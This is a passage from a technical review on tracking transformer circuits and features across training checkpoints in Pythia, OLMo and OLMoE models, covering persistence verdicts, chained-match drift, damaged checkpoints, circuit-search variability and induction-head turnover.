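Once the unit and the relation are fixed, the comparison can lead to one of several conclusions. Further observation could overturn any of them, and a conclusion is worth reporting only if that is possible.

| Verdict | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The unit stays the same, in the stated relation, from one checkpoint to the other | A checkpoint in between at which it fails the test |
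| Change of role | A component stops doing one job and does another | The old job continues, or the new one was there from the start |
| Handover | One component stops filling a role while another takes it up | The old component still fills the role, or the new one already did |
| Splitting | Several later units divide up what one earlier unit did | One of the later units already existed beside the earlier one |
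| Merging | One later unit does what several earlier units did | The earlier units are all still working separately |
| Loss | Nothing fills the role any more | A wider search finds another component that fills it |
| Reappearance | A component resumes a role after a period without it | A test during that period finds it still at work |
| Independent origin | Two mechanisms for one role arose without either contributing to the other | Blocking one during training stops the other from forming |

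The same data can support one kind of sameness between checkpoints but not another. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a period early in training when Pythia models prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In the finished Pythia-160M, head (8,9) does more than any other head to prevent this error. From the end of the sentence, it directs 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name, and its output lowers that name's score. At step 2,000, when the model was most often wrong, the same head directed less than 1% of its attention to that mention and had almost no direct effect on the name's score.

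Head (8,9) is the same component across checkpoints, but at step 2,000 it does not yet function as a suppressor of the repeated name. Calling this a change of role would also require evidence that the head had some other function at step 2,000, which a measurement of suppression can't provide.

The effect of the activations at the second mention of the repeated name also reversed during training. At step 2,000, replacing these activations in layers 3 to 5 with ones from a sentence without the repetition raised the logit difference by 0.95. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered it by 4.12. The original activations therefore harmed the model's answer at first and supported it later. Random vectors of the same length had nearly the same effect as the activations from the other sentence, so the experiment establishes that the effect of this location reversed, but not that the location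 held the same information both times.

Dahiya and Blondin also looked for suppressing heads in two independently trained GPT-2 models, and found them in different places. It is easy to conclude that these heads arose independently, because neither training run could influence the other. That conclusion is much harder to support when two heads come to do the same job within one run, because the first may have shaped the training signal that produced the second. To test this, a researcher would have to interfere with the first head during training and see what happened to the second.

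A finding of loss is the one most likely to be an artefact. A drop in score from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as a loss if the threshold is 0.70, and a search may find nothing because it was done in the wrong place. Fixing the threshold in advance and allowing for an inconclusive result helps. Xun fixed the quantities, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the main data, and included "indeterminate" as a possible outcome. Both of the study's main hypotheses, about how the moment when a model becomes steerable depends on its size and on training time, were judged indeterminate.

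### Why a chain of matches does not secure identity

If two distant checkpoints look too different to match directly, a researcher can match each checkpoint to the next and follow the links. Feature lineages work this way, and Remane similarly used intermediate forms to connect dissimilar organs. But similarity is not transitive, and the similarity lost at each link adds up faster than one might expect.

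Suppose a feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its match at the next checkpoint. Most people would accept that match. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If the direction turns the same way in the same plane at each of four steps, the angles add:

$$\theta = \arccos(0.9) \approx 25.8^\circ, \qquad \cos(4\theta) \approx \cos(103.4^\circ) \approx -0.23$$

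In this worst case, the first and last directions point slightly away from each other, although every link in the chain was strong. If each turn went in a random direction, independent of earlier turns, the expected cosine after four steps would be $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. But training does not turn features at random, and a steady drift would be closer to the worst case. To guarantee an endpoint cosine of at least 0.7 after four steps, every link would need a cosine of about 0.98.

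Correlations between activations behave in a similar way. Let $r_{12}$ be the correlation between a feature's activations at checkpoints 1 and 2, and $r_{23}$ the correlation between checkpoints 2 and 3. The correlation between the endpoints must lie within

$$r_{12}\,r_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

If two successive correlations are both 0.5, the third can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1 ($0.25 \pm 0.75$), so even its sign is undetermined.

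The range is narrower for sparse autoencoder features, because in the usual designs their activations are never negative and are nearly always zero. The correlation between two such features is lowest when they never activate together. If each is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, their correlation can't fall below $-p/(1-p)$, which is about −0.01 for features active on 1% of tokens. This raises the lower limit from −0.5 to roughly zero, so the features at the two ends of the chain can't be opposites, though they can still be unrelated.

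For example, suppose a feature at checkpoint 1 responds to French surnames, one at checkpoint 2 to French and German surnames, and one at checkpoint 3 to German surnames only. If each group of surnames makes up 1% of tokens and the features are either on or off, the correlation between features at consecutive checkpoints is about 0.70. Yet the first and last features never respond to the same token. Someone who compared only consecutive checkpoints would report that the feature persisted, when there had been a merger and then a split.

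The remedy is to report the similarity between the first and last features alongside the similarity of each link in the chain. When every link is strong, similarity between the first and last features supports persistence, while dissimilarity supports gradual transformation, in which case an explanation of the first feature may not apply to the last. If the first and last features are similar but the chain is broken, the feature may have disappeared and returned, or one of the matches may have failed.

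Endpoint similarity is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In Pythia-160M, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but the two directions are more than 70 degrees apart.

### Choosing the checkpoints

A chain can only include checkpoints that someone saved. Many changes come early in training, but even Pythia's dense early checkpoints stop at step 512. Trott estimates from a fitted curve that 1-back attention begins between steps 512 and 2,000, and the only released checkpoint between those two is step 1,000. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints that Trott examined come from the first 1,000 steps, which suits a study of onset but leaves only four for the rest of training.

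Wide gaps between checkpoints can hide temporary changes. When choosing between the two names, Pythia models start near 50% accuracy, fall well below it and then rise to nearly 100%. Comparing only the untrained and finished models would show the improvement but miss the drop. The recovery is also quick. In Pythia-160M, head (8,9)'s attention to the repeated name rises from under 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000, with no released checkpoint in between.

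Dahiya and Blondin therefore retrained the model and published it as *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026), with a checkpoint every 50 steps through most of the first 3,000 steps. Its accuracy is lowest at step 2,850, which a 1,000-step schedule would have missed. But this is a different run from the official one, whose released checkpoints have their lowest accuracy at step 2,000. It shows in detail what such a transition looks like, but it can't fill in the original's missing checkpoints.

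In Xun's data, pushing the 12-billion-parameter model along the probe's direction helped at step 8,000, by about 2.5 standard deviations more than random pushes, but had no clear effect at steps 4,000 or 16,000. The eight checkpoints are too few to show whether this was a brief real effect or noise, since about two of the 48 combinations tested would be expected to pass a threshold of two standard deviations by chance. Xun makes no claim about the result and recommends denser sampling.

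A researcher also can't safely interpolate between checkpoints, because weights may not move in a straight line from one to the next. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) compared the direction in which each weight in Pythia-70M moved over one 1,000-step interval with the direction of its net movement over the next five intervals. For the large weight matrices, after an early period of training, the two directions agreed less than half the time.

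A practical approach is to test a few widely spaced checkpoints first, then test more within the interval where the result changes. If the role passes to a different component only once, about eight tests are enough to locate the change among Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints. This approach can miss brief changes, so a claim that a mechanism persists should state the largest gap between tested checkpoints.

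### Damaged checkpoints

Sometimes the file labelled with a given step does not contain the model from that step. Wang, Tang and Qi report a "Pythia-1B checkpoint defect" in one checkpoint, step 116,000. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, as they should be, but the file between them appears to hold weights from a different training run. It is also the only checkpoint in that series exported through a different process. According to Wang, Tang and Qi, the file has been wrong since the first upload and users cannot repair it. They excluded every measurement that used it, including those at later checkpoints whose five-step history included it.

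By the definitions above, a researcher who didn't know about the defect might report that every mechanism in the model was lost at step 116,000 and reappeared 1,000 steps later.

Pythia-2.8B had the opposite problem. Xun computed a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that depends on a file's whole contents, and found files with different step labels but identical weights. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced five successive releases of this model and found faults in the latest three. In the most recent release of the version trained on the standard Pile, the error depends on which file format the software loads. One set of files contains the same weights at every step, so every feature would seem to persist unchanged throughout training. Another contains the weights, at the matching step, of the model labelled as trained on the deduplicated Pile, so the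 features would develop plausibly but belong to the wrong model.

Li also found evidence that the "deduplicated" 2.8B model was trained on the standard Pile. When Li restarted training from the model's first checkpoint, using the standard Pile consistently produced weights slightly closer to the published ones. Li calls this evidence convincing but not conclusive. If Li is right, anyone who looks up what the model was trained on between two checkpoints will find the wrong text. EleutherAI, the group that released Pythia, was already fixing the corrupt files when Li wrote. Other checkpoints were missing for a time, as users reported in the discussion *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, and a maintainer later uploaded those for the 12B model.

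Xun recommends hashing every checkpoint before using it. That catches duplicates but would not catch the Pythia-1B defect, because the stray file differs from all the others. Comparing each checkpoint's weights with those of its neighbours catches both faults. Duplicates have a distance of zero, and a stray checkpoint is far from both its neighbours, which are close to each other.

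## Following a circuit through the Pythia checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues began this line of work by searching for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at all 154 checkpoints. Earlier studies had followed mechanisms through training only in toy models or small models of a different type. Tigges and colleagues asked whether an explanation of a circuit at one checkpoint still holds after more training, and found that it largely does. This finding depends on how they chose the heads and on how repeatable a circuit search is.

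### Four tasks and an automated search

A circuit search needs a task with a measurable right answer and a corrupted input that changes this answer. Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that small models can learn and that other researchers had already studied in fully trained models.

| Task | Input | Preferred answer | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | "Mary" replaces the second "John" |
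| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any two digits above 32 | The start year ends in 01 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | "The key on the cabinet" |

For the IOI and pronoun tasks they measured the logit difference between the two answers, over 70 examples each. The other two tasks have several right and wrong answers, so they compared total probabilities instead, over 200 examples each. For a war that began in 1732, the score is

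$$\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the two digits $y$.

Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely fell. The only marked decline was in Pythia-70m, the weakest model, whose performance on subject-verb agreement fell late in training. But a model's mechanism can change while its performance stays steady, so Tigges and colleagues had to examine the mechanisms directly.

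The exact way to find a circuit is to corrupt each edge in turn and rerun the model, which would take far too long for hundreds of checkpoints. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the performance score changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the change that corruption would cause gives an estimate of the whole effect. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write this estimate for a component $c$ as

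$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $x$ is the normal input, $x'$ is the corrupted one, $a_c$ is the component's output and $L$ is the performance score. Tigges and colleagues used the same principle to score edges instead of whole components. This method scores all edges together, in a number of runs that doesn't depend on the model's size.

The estimate fails where the score has levelled off. Suppose the score equals a component's activation up to a ceiling of 1, and the activation is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the component would lower the score from 1 to 0. But slightly changing an activation of 3 doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

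Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted input and the normal one. With five points, the activations in the example would be 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the two points below the ceiling and 0 at the others, which averages to 0.4. The estimate becomes $0.4 \times (0-3) = -1.2$, close to the true effect of −1. (The real method takes its steps between the vectors for the input words, not between activations.)

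Tigges and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of their scores, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while every other edge carried corrupted activations. They used a binary search over circuit sizes from a single edge to 5% of the model's edges, which tries a size in the middle of the range, then a smaller one if that circuit passes or a larger one if it fails. They warn that circuits found at the earliest checkpoints generally mean little, because the model can't yet do the task.

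### Heads that gain and lose roles

Tigges and colleagues then scored the attention heads in each circuit for four roles: induction head, successor head, copy-suppression head and name-mover. For name-movers they used Wang and colleagues' copy score. For copy suppression they used a test that keeps one part of a head's behaviour and removes the rest:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

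$D_{\text{MA}}$ measures how far the model's predictions move when the head's whole output is replaced by its average. $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ measures how far they move when only the head's suppression of already predicted words is kept. If a head only suppresses such words, $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is close to zero and the score is close to 1.

The strength of each role at each checkpoint is the sum of the scores for that role across all the heads in a circuit. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and successor heads at about the same time. Name-movers appeared during or just before the rise in IOI performance. The total successor score later fell, although performance on the greater-than task did not.

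Tigges and colleagues examined individual heads in Pythia-160m to see how this could happen. Head (4,6) was a name-mover only from about 4 to 30 billion tokens, which is less than a tenth of training, or around a dozen of Pythia's regular checkpoints. It lost the role abruptly. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its successor score towards the end of training, just as head (11,0) gained a higher one. Tigges and colleagues report that when a head lost its role, other heads often took its place.

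Heads (5,9) and (11,0) look like a case of handover, but the successor score alone can't confirm it. To compute the score, Tigges and colleagues passed each word's vector through the model's first MLP and the head's OV matrix, then to the logits. A change in the first MLP could therefore lower head (5,9)'s score even if the head itself stayed the same. The successor score, like the copy score, leaves out attention. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the number of successor heads could fall while each one's effect on the logits grew, which would explain why performance held steady.

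They also suggest that self-repair may contribute, with other components compensating as the backup name-movers do in GPT-2 small, but they did not test this.

### Measuring each step of the IOI algorithm

The heads in a circuit can change while the procedure they carry out stays the same. To test for this, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160m solves the IOI task, then measured how much each step depended on heads of the expected types at other checkpoints.

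The finished model's procedure resembles the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, with some differences. Copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance by lowering the score of the right name, but they help in Pythia by lowering the score of the repeated name. Pythia-160m also has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, so its S-inhibition heads get their information from induction heads. The larger Pythia models use both duplicate-token heads and induction heads.

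The measurements use path patching, with $e_h$ as the change in the logit difference when the altered output of head $h$ reaches only the chosen receivers. For a set $H$ of heads with the expected role, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_{h \in H} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

A ratio of 100% would mean that no other heads affected those receivers. Tigges and colleagues computed one ratio for each step:

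| Step of the procedure | Heads in $H$ | Receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | Name-movers and copy-suppression heads | The logits |
| Steer the name-movers | S-inhibition heads | Name-movers |
| Detect the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads |

They chose the heads in $H$ again at each checkpoint. To count as a name-mover or copy-suppression head, a head had to score above 10% on the test for that role. An S-inhibition head had to pass a causal test: removing the information it sends about a name's position had to lower the logit difference and shift the name-movers' attention from the correct name to the repeated one. For induction and duplicate-token heads, they required only an above-average score and then inspected the attention patterns.

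Tigges and colleagues applied these tests to models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used every Pythia-160m checkpoint after the circuit formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The ratios were generally above 50%, and those for the heads that write the answer were above 70%. No ratio shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm is stable.

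### What the steady ratios support

If heads of some unknown type had taken over a step, the ratio for that step would have fallen. This did not happen on a large scale in any of the models. That result is good evidence that after the circuit forms, Pythia models keep relying on the same types of head in the same arrangement, which the previous section called the role structure.

The ratios don't show that any component persists. They would stay the same if every name-mover head at one checkpoint were replaced by a different head at the next, as long as the new heads accounted for the same share of the effect. Similarly, fish and mice form somites by the same process with partly different genes. A monitor on head (4,6) would have lost the signal at 30 billion tokens, even though the algorithm was "stable".

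The labels also cover a wide range of heads. Wang and colleagues' name-movers in GPT-2 small had copy scores above 95%, while the threshold in the Pythia study was 10%. A head whose score fell from 90% to 15% would count as a name-mover at both checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary and argue that applying them consistently still allows a fair comparison. This works for checking whether some head fills the role, but it hides changes in how well the head fills it.

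Tigges and colleagues compared only checkpoints that already had every type of head the algorithm needs, so the ratios can't show whether the model used another method earlier. It may well have, since Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models prefer the repeated name for a period early in training.

A second algorithm could also run alongside the one that Tigges and colleagues measured. If heads with the expected roles account for 70% of the direct effect on the logits, other heads account for 30%, and for the earlier steps that remainder can approach half. The ratio's denominator counts only heads, so the ratio would not fall if some of the computation moved to an MLP.

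High ratios for the separate steps do not guarantee a high ratio for the whole procedure. If the ratios were 70%, 50% and 50%, and the shares simply multiplied, the three-step chain would account for only 17.5% of the effect. The shares do not multiply exactly, partly because the copy-suppression heads work without input from the S-inhibition heads, but all three ratios can still be fairly high while much of the computation takes other routes.

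Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one simple task in one family of models. They expect that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may show different trends.

### Overlap between circuits from different checkpoints

The ratios concern roles, so Tigges and colleagues separately measured how much the components themselves change. They used the Jaccard overlap, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They compared each circuit with those from earlier checkpoints, using a weighted average to smooth out short-term fluctuations.

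Larger models had higher overlaps and fewer abrupt changes than Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. In the pronoun task, the components changed substantially even late in training, so a researcher who had explained that circuit, say, two thirds of the way through training could not assume that it contained the same components at the end.

Smoothed similarity to earlier checkpoints can stay high while a circuit changes slowly and completely, just as a chain of good matches can link two unlike features. Comparing each checkpoint with the final one is therefore more informative. In this comparison, Tigges and colleagues found larger fluctuations, as components entered and left the circuits throughout training, but similarity trended upward as the circuits gradually came to resemble the final one. Overlap between weighted edges showed the same trend more smoothly.

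These overlaps are hard to interpret without a baseline, because large circuits overlap more by chance. Pythia-160m has 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLPs). Two random sets of 50 components would share about 16, for an overlap of 0.19. Two random sets of 100 would share about 64, for an overlap of 0.47. A difference in size also limits how high the overlap can be. If a circuit of 40 components lies entirely within one of 80, the overlap is only 0.5.

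Both problems matter here because circuit size varied a lot during training, with no clear pattern. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and average circuit size of 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Larger circuits could therefore explain part of the higher overlap in larger models.

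### How much two searches of one model disagree

Some of the turnover between checkpoints may come from the search program rather than from training. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much circuits vary when the model stays the same, using five finished Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used a copying task. The model sees five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers made four sets of prompts, each using words of a different frequency in Pythia's training text, and a control set that mixed frequencies. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare.

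They found the circuits with ACDC, a program that corrupts each edge in turn and removes it if the model's predictions barely change. They ran it three times for each model and set, drawing fresh words each time, which produced 75 circuits. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the edges of two circuits from the same model.

| Model | Prompts from the same frequency band | Prompts from different bands |
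|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Two searches of Pythia-1.4b shared well under half of their combined edges, even with the model, the task and the frequency of the words held fixed. Searching one checkpoint of that model twice could therefore give an edge overlap of 0.38. A researcher who found the same overlap between two checkpoints might wrongly report that most of the circuit had changed.

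This can happen when two edges are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information to the output. Removing either one makes little difference, because the other remains. The program removes whichever edge it ranks as less important and then has to keep the other. A slight difference in the prompts can change which edge it removes. Both of the resulting circuits work, so neither is the only correct one.

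Changing the frequency of the words lowered the overlap by a further 0.013 to 0.032. The differences are statistically reliable, so the program selects slightly different edges for rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether these edges have effects specific to those words.

The researchers started with the core of edges that appeared for all five sets of prompts, then added the edges that were unique to one set. The average improvement in accuracy on the other sets was 81% as large as on the set the edges came from in Pythia-70m, rising to 97% in Pythia-1.4b, which suggests that the added edges were not specialised. Only 1–2% of the unique edges recurred in repeated searches. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most sets alone recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

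Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but appear to perform the same computation. To check that their circuit-comparison procedure could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to answer by one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the procedure detected differences in both the circuits' edges and their functions. A smaller repetition of the original experiment, using a subject-verb agreement task, again found circuits with different edges but interchangeable functions.

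The finding comes from fully trained models on simple tasks. The test compares prompts rather than checkpoints, and it could miss very small effects. Weights change during training, so some of the turnover between checkpoints may reflect real changes in the mechanism. But the overlap between two edge sets can't distinguish a new mechanism from a different selection of redundant edges.

Tigges and colleagues found more stable circuits in larger models, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found lower overlap between searches in large models. These results may be compatible, because the first concerns components and the second concerns edges, and two circuits can contain the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. The programs and tasks also differed, so the size of any disagreement is hard to judge.

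Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that many earlier studies evaluate circuits too generously because they keep every outgoing connection of a component if the search selected even one of them. In their data, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They include Tigges and colleagues' study in this criticism. The criticism applies to that study's component overlaps and head scores, but its 80% test did corrupt individual edges outside the circuit.

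The choice of program also matters. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited EAP-IG to circuits of the same size as ACDC's, those circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately and may select edges that do not connect. Tigges and colleagues' circuits could grow until they reached 80%, so this result does not invalidate them. But they may contain many edges the task does not need, and these edges could vary from one checkpoint to the next.

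### Comparisons with other methods and other tasks

Li and Subramani tested circuits in five finished models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on six tasks that included IOI, addition and science questions. For each task, they searched for a separate circuit in each of 1,000 examples, then defined the task's circuit as the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. They used both EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with another signal passed back through the layers.

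For the same model and task, the circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Removing another task's circuit also lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit. On average, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more with EAP-IG and 5.4 points more with relevance patching. The circuits shared many MLPs, which seem to do work that most tasks need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs.

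This weakens the evidence from overlap between checkpoints. If two IOI circuits from different stages of training share most of their components, those components may be general-purpose ones that would also appear in a circuit for addition. The overlap shows that the model kept its name-copying mechanism only if it is greater than the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

Searching at a finer scale makes circuits more specific to a task but less consistent across its examples. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points more than removing another task's circuit. But at a typical setting, the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. So even at a single checkpoint, a task may have no fixed set of neurons for a researcher to look for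 at the next checkpoint.

### The OLMo-2-1B series

Li and Subramani also followed circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used eight checkpoints from the main stage of training and two from after annealing, a final stage in which the learning rate falls while the model trains on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. Pythia models train on the same collection of text throughout, so their checkpoints can't show the effect of such a change in data.

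At each checkpoint they searched for a new circuit and measured its necessity. This compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of other components, matched in number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

For IOI, circuits built from the top 30% of components for each example had a necessity of 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. After annealing, necessity fell to 9–13%.

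The fall is not straightforward evidence that the model stopped relying on its old circuit and replaced it with another mechanism, because Li and Subramani searched for a new circuit at each checkpoint. A replacement mechanism should have appeared in the new circuit and made that circuit necessary.

Alternatively, the random removals may have become more harmful. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and Li and Subramani found that removing even a handful at random greatly reduces its accuracy. Suppose the intact model is always right, and removing the circuit leaves it with 10% accuracy. If removing a random set leaves 70%, necessity is 60%. If removing a random set later leaves only 20%, necessity falls to 10%, even though removing the circuit does as much damage as before.

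Li and Subramani's results on another task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, show how sensitive the measure is. After annealing, the intact model answered 93–98% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 28–30% when the circuit was removed and to 38–63% when a random set was removed. With smaller circuits, removing the random set lowered accuracy as much as removing the circuit.

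Another possibility is that the model came to use components that vary more from one sentence to the next. For this series, the task circuit included only components that recurred in at least 95% of the examples, so the test would miss the part of the mechanism that varies between sentences. When Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components for each example, the recurring components covered 19–26% of a typical IOI circuit during most of the main stage, but only 7% after annealing.

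Li and Subramani found a case of this in Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing the top features for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by more than 100,000. The recurring features appeared to encode the sentence template, and the features that selected the name differed between examples.

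The OLMo result is therefore inconclusive for now, but it gives researchers a reason to re-examine a circuit after annealing. To decide between the explanations, they would need the accuracies behind each necessity score and a test of the earlier circuit's components at the later checkpoint.

### Controls for a circuit comparison

A researcher should first measure how much her circuits vary at a single checkpoint. She can run the search several times with fresh examples of the task, then compare the overlap within each checkpoint to the overlap between checkpoints. If the overlap is 0.60 between two searches at 150 billion tokens, and 0.58 between a search at 150 billion and one at 300 billion, she has little evidence of change. An overlap of 0.25 between the checkpoints would be much stronger evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that two to five searches per condition are enough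 to detect differences as small as those in their data.

Repeated searches take a lot of computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues' extraction took about 736 GPU-hours for five fully trained models. Most researchers couldn't repeat that at all 154 checkpoints, but they could do it at the two or three on which a claim depends. They could also keep only the edges that most of the searches select, which raised the circuits' accuracy by about 5 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments.

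The researcher should use the same program, examples, corrupted inputs and cut-off at every checkpoint, and report circuit sizes alongside overlaps. Moving ACDC's cut-off by one step in either direction changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three. Even a fixed rule such as "keep 80% of performance" can set a different target at different checkpoints. If the model's logit difference grows from 1 to 4, the difference the circuit has to produce grows from 0.8 to 3.2.

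Interpreting the overlap between two circuits requires two baselines. Random sets of the same sizes give the overlap expected by chance, and circuits for unrelated tasks at the same checkpoint give the overlap due to machinery that many tasks share. If the early and late IOI circuits overlap no more than the late IOI and addition circuits do, their similarity is little evidence that they share a name-copying mechanism.

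Because addresses stay fixed within a run, a researcher can also take the edges found at one checkpoint and test them at another. If the early circuit keeps most of the later model's performance, the differences between the edges found at the two checkpoints may matter little. She should test in both directions and account for circuit size. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

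Finally, she should track specific heads as well as roles. At each checkpoint, she can record the effect of the heads that currently pass the name-mover test and the effect of the heads that passed it at the start. In Pythia-160m, the effect of the current name-movers could remain steady past 30 billion tokens while the effect of head (4,6) disappeared. Reporting both effects would show readers that the role persisted after that head stopped filling it.

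## When different heads do the same job at different times

When a circuit contains different heads at two checkpoints, researchers can't tell how the change happened from the overlap between the two sets of heads alone. New heads may have joined the old ones, one head may have taken over from another, or a second mechanism may have formed independently of the first.

### One overlap, different histories

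In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads at up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1b, OLMo-1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small networks in a layer. All three models use about a billion parameters per token.

Xu tested the heads on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained a token A followed by a token B, then unrelated tokens, then A again. An induction head should attend from the second A back to B, so Xu divided each head's attention to B by its average attention to the other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if this ratio was above 50.

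For each model, Xu took the first checkpoint where any head passed and compared the heads that passed there with those that passed at the end. The Jaccard overlap was 0.33 in Pythia-1b and OLMo-1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for cut-offs between 30 and 100.

An overlap of 0.33 can result from very different changes. If six heads do the job at first and three of them are later replaced, the two sets share 3 of 9 heads, and half of the original heads have lost the role. If two heads do the job at first and four more join them, the sets share 2 of 6 heads, and both original heads have kept the role.

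The counts below follow from Xu's overlaps, the sizes of the final circuits and the heads that Xu reports as lost.

| Model | Kept | Lost | Joined | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

OLMo-1B only gained heads, Pythia-1b mostly lost them, and in OLMoE new heads replaced most of the early ones. Some of the changes were large. In OLMoE, heads (7,15) and (6,1) started with the highest ratios, 165 and 156, and fell to 3 and 1. Whether others count as changes depends on the cut-off. Pythia-1b's head (5,7) fell from 164 to about 50, and OLMo-1B's head (12,8) joined the circuit with a final ratio of 56.

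Xu also counted attention sinks, which are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token, regardless of what that token is. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia-1b, from 11 to 202 in OLMo-1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink after becoming one. Every early sink in Pythia-1b was therefore still a sink at the end, but the early and late sets overlap by only 7/63, or 0.11. Judged by overlap alone, the sinks would look less stable than the induction heads.

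Xu concludes that turnover is a property of specialised computation and not of the sink, but did not test why heads stay sinks. Part of the reason may be that the test inputs were random tokens. A head can attend mostly to the first token when the input lacks the patterns it responds to, and random tokens lack those patterns for most specialised heads. A head could therefore change its job on ordinary text and still count as a sink throughout training.

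### What became of the lost induction heads

A head that no longer attends to B may still contribute to induction. Xu therefore set groups of heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B. In Pythia-1b, removing the three lost heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed. Removing them from the finished model, where all three had become attention sinks, made no clear difference (a gain of 0.3 points).

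In OLMoE, removing the lost heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at first and still lowered it by 4.0 at the end. One of them, head (10,2), had become a sink, and removing it alone had almost no effect. Head (6,1) had become a duplicate-token head, attending from the second A to the first A, one token to the left of its former target. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of the finished model's accuracy of about 4–5% on this test.

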